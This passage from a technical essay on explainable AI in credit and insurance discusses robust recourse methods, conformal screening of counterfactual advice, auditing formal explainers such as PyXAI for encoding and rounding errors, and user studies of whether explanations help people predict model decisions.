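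Robust advice may also burden some demographic groups more than others. With 24 linear models, the gap in success rates between groups was generally larger for ORPM's robust advice than for advice aimed at a single model. On the *Give Me Some Credit* data, the gap between people under 40 and older people was 36.7 percentage points at a small effort limit and 19.6 at a larger one. But on the COMPAS reoffending data, a larger limit widened the gap between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Many of these estimates are imprecise.

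Advice that satisfies every model on a list can fail on a new model. On *Give Me Some Credit*, ORPM's advice always satisfied the 24 linear models used to compute it but never satisfied all of 50 new ones, while ElliCE's advice satisfied all 50 in 99% of cases. On the German data with a limit of 5, ORPM's advice satisfied all the new models in 99% of cases and ElliCE's in 27%. Jabbari drew the new models from an ellipsoid like the one ElliCE uses, which should have favoured ElliCE, yet ORPM did at least as well on four of the six datasets. A lender can't tell in advance which method will work better on new models, so it should test its advice on models that weren't used to compute it.

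### Screening advice by the likely outcome

Robust recourse guarantees a decision but not the real-world outcome the model predicts. In insurance, that outcome is a claim, and a customer who makes an expensive change wants the risk to fall, not just the model's estimate of it. *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a flood insurance customer in Florida. If the customer moves some of the insured contents to the upper floors, the predicted loss falls from 46% to 31% of the insured value. But the new prediction is so uncertain that its 80% upper limit is 56%, which is above the original 46%.

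They compute such limits with *conformal prediction*, which measures a model's errors on calibration cases it did not train on. Suppose 80% of the actual outcomes were within 0.25 of the predictions. Adding 0.25 to a prediction then gives an upper limit that holds at least about 80% of the time for new cases from the same population. Fernandes Machado and Huang use a version that gives wider limits where the model is less certain. They keep a recommendation only if its upper limit, not just its prediction, meets the target.

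Let A be the set of profiles that pass this screen, y the target and α the permitted error rate, here 20%. For a new person with features X and actual outcome Y, drawn from the same population as the calibration cases, they prove that

Pr(X ∈ A and Y > y) ≤ α.

This bound is weaker than a promise that 80% of accepted recommendations will work. Out of 1,000 people, it allows up to 200 to pass the screen and still miss the target. If 900 people pass, at most about 22% of them miss it. If 400 pass, up to half may miss it, and if 200 or fewer pass, all of them may.

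The bound also describes people who already have a profile in A, not those who change their features to reach it. Drivers who never brake hard may be careful in many other ways, so someone who only stops braking hard may not become as safe. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that their counterfactuals are not causal claims and that the bound doesn't cover the specific recommendation a search selects.

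They tested the screen on 98,058 synthetic car insurance policies based on a Canadian programme that records driving behaviour. One driver had a predicted claim frequency of 22% a year and a target of 20%. Avoiding extreme acceleration lowered the prediction to 18%, but the upper limit was still 35%. Avoiding both rush-hour driving and extreme braking lowered the prediction to 10% and the upper limit to 20%, so that advice passed the screen.

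Between 0.2% and 3.8% of the recommendations from four standard methods passed the screen. Those that passed required changing an average of 2.69 of the three features drivers could change, compared with 1.40 without the screen. But the predicted reduction in claim frequency was also larger, at 61% instead of 26%.

The 20% bound probably adds little here. A driver exceeds the target by making even one claim, and only about one driver in a thousand had a predicted frequency as high as 22%. Very likely, then, fewer than 20% of all drivers claim in a year, and if so, the bound holds without any screening. For the flood data, no recommendation could pass at the 80% level, so Fernandes Machado and Huang chose those with the lowest upper limits, which provides no guarantee.

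### A promise to honour the advice

All these methods make the person do more in case the lender changes its model. The lender could instead promise that anyone who makes the recommended change within, say, 12 months will get the loan. It would keep a copy of the old model and run it on the applicant's new details. A conjunctive counterfactual explanation would supply the terms of this promise, since it lists both the features to change and the features to keep.

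The main argument for a promise to honor the advice after the model is replaced is that the lender decides when to retrain, so it is fair for the lender to bear the risk. Such a promise also works for any type of model and requires no guess about future ones. Most importantly, it lets more people act. In Jabbari's test on the German data, it would raise the success rate from 57.2% to 92.5%, because people would need to satisfy only one model.

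The main argument against it is that the lender may have to approve loans it now has good reason to expect will fail. If retraining shows that renting a deposit box doesn't predict repayment, the lender still owes a loan to everyone who rented one on its advice. Even when people truly improve, if the advice brings them only to a 50% chance of repayment, about half will default, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. A lender that expects such losses has a reason to tighten its rule in advance, as Fokkema and colleagues describe, or to give less advice.

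A fixed period also excludes slow changes. Someone can reduce a credit card balance within 12 months, but not complete a degree. A longer period increases the chance that the economy changes and the old model no longer predicts well who can repay.

None of the studies above tests such a promise, so its cost is unknown. It seems best suited to changes that take a few months and have a clear causal effect on repayment, such as paying off debt. The lender should set the target well inside the approval region, which protects both the borrower and the bank from default. For changes that take years, robust advice is better, with a plain warning that the bank may have a different model by then.

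## Checking an explanation and testing it on people

Suppose a bank gives an auditor the explanation {no savings, no guarantor} for a refusal and describes it as guaranteed. A solver found no approved applicant with those two facts, but it searched a logical encoding of the model, so the auditor has to check that the encoding matches the model as well as check the proof. To do this, they need the encoding, the explainer's settings, the set of inputs that the claim covers and permission to run the deployed system.

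### Does the encoding match the deployed system?

A deployed system often changes the data before the model receives it, for example by filling in missing values. Suppose the bank rounds incomes to the nearest £1,000 and then approves anyone with at least £30,000. An encoding that omits the rounding would classify an applicant with £29,600 as refused, but the bank would approve them. A proof about incomes just below £30,000 could then be wrong about the bank's decisions even if the solver worked correctly.

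The auditor should run the encoding and the deployed system on the same inputs, starting with the applicant's own. Random inputs can easily miss rare cases, so the test should also include missing values, tied votes and values on both sides of each threshold. A single disagreement proves that the encoding is wrong, but errors can go undetected unless the test covers every possible input.

Tied votes have caused an error in PyXAI, the library for explaining tree models. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported bugs in the library in 2025. The developers' reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, confirms that PyXAI mishandled random forests whose trees split evenly between two classes. If a forest of four trees refuses applicants on a 2–2 vote but the encoding treats the tie as an approval, the solver can wrongly conclude that certain features guarantee approval.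 The developers fixed the bug and expect such cases to be rarer in forests with more trees. With two classes, an odd number of trees prevents ties.

### Exact and rounded arithmetic

An encoding can contain the right weights and still differ from the deployed model, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. If a computer then subtracts 16,777,216, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction before adding 1, it gets 1. Different hardware and software add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

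Verifiers usually prove claims about exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such a claim can be false for the deployed network. They also built networks whose behaviour changed with the computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed some of these changes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that two verifiers could give false guarantees.

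Szász and colleagues designed their networks to make verifiers give wrong results, so their findings don't show how often ordinary explanations fail. Rounding normally changes a network's output very little, so it matters mainly when two classes have almost equal scores. The auditor can ask for a proof that the predicted class's score stays above every other class's score by more than the largest possible rounding error. Szász and colleagues also point to making the verifier follow the deployed system's exact precision, rounding and order of operations, which must then never vary. Another option they give is fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error.

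### Is the set really sufficient?

The easiest test is to run the deployed system on many applicants with no savings and no guarantor. A single approval refutes the bank's claim. If the system approves none of them, the auditor still has to confirm the proof.

Many SAT solvers can write out a step-by-step proof that a small separate program can check. The check confirms that the constraints have no solution, but not that they describe the model correctly. A second explainer with its own encoding can test both. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) presents one for tree models that uses answer set programming, whereas PyXAI uses SAT. Two correct tools can return different explanations, so the auditor should use the second tool to test the bank's set rather than to compute a new explanation.

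Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, warns that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the explainers for bugs. The most thorough remedy so far is for monotonic classifiers. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the algorithms for explaining these classifiers are correct, and then extracted working code from the proofs. The guarantee assumes that the classifier is monotonic, which the auditor still has to establish.

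If the model is monotonic, the auditor may not need a solver, because the algorithms in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) only run the classifier on chosen inputs. Testing sufficiency takes a single run, which the auditor can do on the deployed system itself, so there is no risk of encoding the model incorrectly.

### Can any feature be dropped?

For each listed feature, the bank should supply an input that has the other listed values but gets a different decision. For example, an approved applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor shows that "no savings" has to stay in the explanation. The auditor can check each example by running the deployed system once, without trusting any solver. If the bank can't supply an example for a feature, its solver may have run out of time, and the feature may be unnecessary.

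The bank and the auditor also have to agree on what counts as a reason. PyXAI's developers attribute most of the reported errors to a difference in definitions, which they illustrate with a model that approves a medicine. The model approves anyone over 5 who is either at most 30 or has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the only sufficient explanation based on exact values is {age 25}. PyXAI uses the conditions inside the trees instead, which gives two explanations:

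- over 5 and at most 30
- over 5 and unvaccinated

An auditor who works with exact values would reject "over 5 and unvaccinated", because vaccination makes no difference at age 25. But without an upper age limit, vaccination does matter, so the explanation is minimal under PyXAI's definition. The conditions are also more informative than exact values, because a doctor who knows that the medicine is unsafe for children can see from "over 5" that the model is wrong, but not from "age 25".

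### Over which inputs does the claim hold?

The auditor needs the permitted range of every feature, all the constraints between features and, for a neural network, the limit on how far the free features can move. They should also check that at least one possible applicant with no savings and no guarantor satisfies the constraints. If a mistyped income limit, for example, ruled out all such applicants, the solver would find no counterexample whatever the model does.

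To test this, the auditor drops the requirement that the decision be different and has the solver look for any applicant with those two facts. If there is none, the proof is worthless because it would hold whatever the classifier decided.

Whether an explanation is correct can also depend on the tool's settings. In PyXAI, the user can include constraints that link the conditions in the trees, such as the fact that anyone over 30 is also over 5. According to the developers, two of the incorrect contrastive explanations in the 2025 paper do not appear when these constraints are included.

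### When the provider chooses the convenient explanation

An explanation can pass all these checks and still hide something important. Suppose a bank refuses anyone without savings who either has no guarantor or is a woman. For a woman with neither savings nor a guarantor, there are two sufficient explanations:

- no savings and no guarantor
- no savings and being a woman

If the bank shows the woman only the explanation that omits gender, that explanation's proof is correct and every feature in it is necessary. Changing only her gender would not reverse the refusal, so testing that change would not reveal a problem. But if she found a guarantor, the bank would still refuse her, while it would approve a man in the same position.

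The auditor should therefore ask for every explanation or, if there are too many, ask whether gender appears in any of them. Marques-Silva describes a SAT-based method that checks this for random forests orders of magnitude faster than a direct translation into a more complex logic. The auditor can also ask in what order the explainer tested the features, because the explainer is more likely to keep those it tests last. A bank that fixes this order before making any decisions can't adjust it to hide an embarrassing reason.

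### Do explanations help people predict the model?

A correct explanation is of little use if readers misunderstand it, but researchers seldom test whether they do. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of the works stated that explanations serve users, although most had not tested their explanations on users.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much correctness itself helps. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch, more accurately for some groups than for others. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 new curves. Guessing would be right half the time.

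| Overlap between heatmap and true stretch | Correct predictions | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The gap of 14.6 percentage points between the 100% and 70% conditions was fairly large (0.76 standard deviations), but the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with a perfect heatmap, some people predicted well and others did little better than guessing. A proof can remove errors from an explanation, but this study suggests that many readers would still not learn how the model works. The heatmaps resembled feature attributions, so the result may not apply to sufficient sets.

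The evidence on rules comes from Anchors, which searches for sufficient conditions by sampling. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed 438 people a model's loan decisions in one of six displays. Average comprehension scores were highest for LIME (41.2) and lowest for Anchors (23.0). However, participants had to identify the most influential feature and the direction in which features pushed the decision, information that LIME displays but an Anchors rule does not. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people understand sufficient conditions.

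Bassan and colleagues state that sufficient and contrastive reasons have helped people predict a model's decisions better than weighted scores have. The studies they cite tested heuristic methods, including Anchors, so they are not direct evidence about explanations with formal guarantees.

The loan study also shows why trust is a poor measure of success. People who understood the model better tended to trust it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they noticed its bias in favour of men, which was a good reason to distrust it.

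### Do counterfactuals improve decisions?

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, compared single counterfactual points with ranges of values, which are closer in form to guaranteed explanations. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive points, ranges, feature importance scores or no explanation. Participants first estimated house prices while seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with no explanation, ranges reduced the error by 0.164 on the study's scale, points by 0.123 and importance scores by 0.097. Only the reduction from ranges was statistically significant.

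The three types of explanation did not differ significantly, although the paper concludes that ranges are clearly superior. When participants later had to predict the AI's output without help, no group did significantly better than another. People who had seen ranges also chose to rely on the AI more often than those without explanations, so they may have estimated prices better just because they stayed closer to its prediction.

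*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested a wider range of explanations for lending decisions. Each of 288 people decided eight loan applications with one of six types of help, including Anchors rules and counterfactuals from DiCE. Counterfactuals raised the estimated odds of a correct decision by 48% and feature-based explanations by 40%, but neither effect was significant at the study's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.015 and 0.035). Rules had no comparable effect. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature-based explanations, although they made at least as many correct decisions with counterfactuals.

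These participants acted as loan officers, whereas an applicant needs to find a change that works. The 2026 study *Rules or Weights?* includes a task similar to the applicant's. Participants see either a decision tree or weighted factors, then try to alter the AI's output by changing one attribute as little as possible.

Researchers have also studied which advice people prefer. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), preferences often did not match the standard measures of a good counterfactual. In the main study, researchers interviewed 43 people to learn how they choose, including whether they favour changes they find easier. Preferences matter because people are unlikely to follow advice they dislike, but they can also prefer advice that fails.

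### Testing the guarantee itself

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand that a sufficient explanation holds "whatever the other features are". Ignatiev and colleagues tested conjunctive counterfactual explanations only by computer. Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer necessary reasons because earlier research in cognitive science found that people like short explanations.

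A direct test would be easy to run with the original loan rule, which approves anyone who has a guarantor or has both a steady job and savings. Participants would learn that having no savings and no guarantor was sufficient for a refusal, without seeing the rule. They would then predict the decision for two other applicants:

- One has no savings and no guarantor but a better job. The right answer is "refuse".
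- One has savings but no guarantor. The right answer is "impossible to tell", because the decision depends on whether they have a steady job.

Someone who answers "approve" for the applicant with savings has taken a sufficient reason for refusal to be a necessary one. This mistake could lead a refused applicant to save for a year and give up their job, expecting the savings alone to be enough.

To test advice, researchers could give one group a conjunctive explanation ("gain savings and keep your job") and another group only the counterfactual point or a SHAP ranking. Everyone would choose from the same list of changes, some of which include losing the job. The researchers would then run each choice through the model to find the share of people in each group who picked a change that works.
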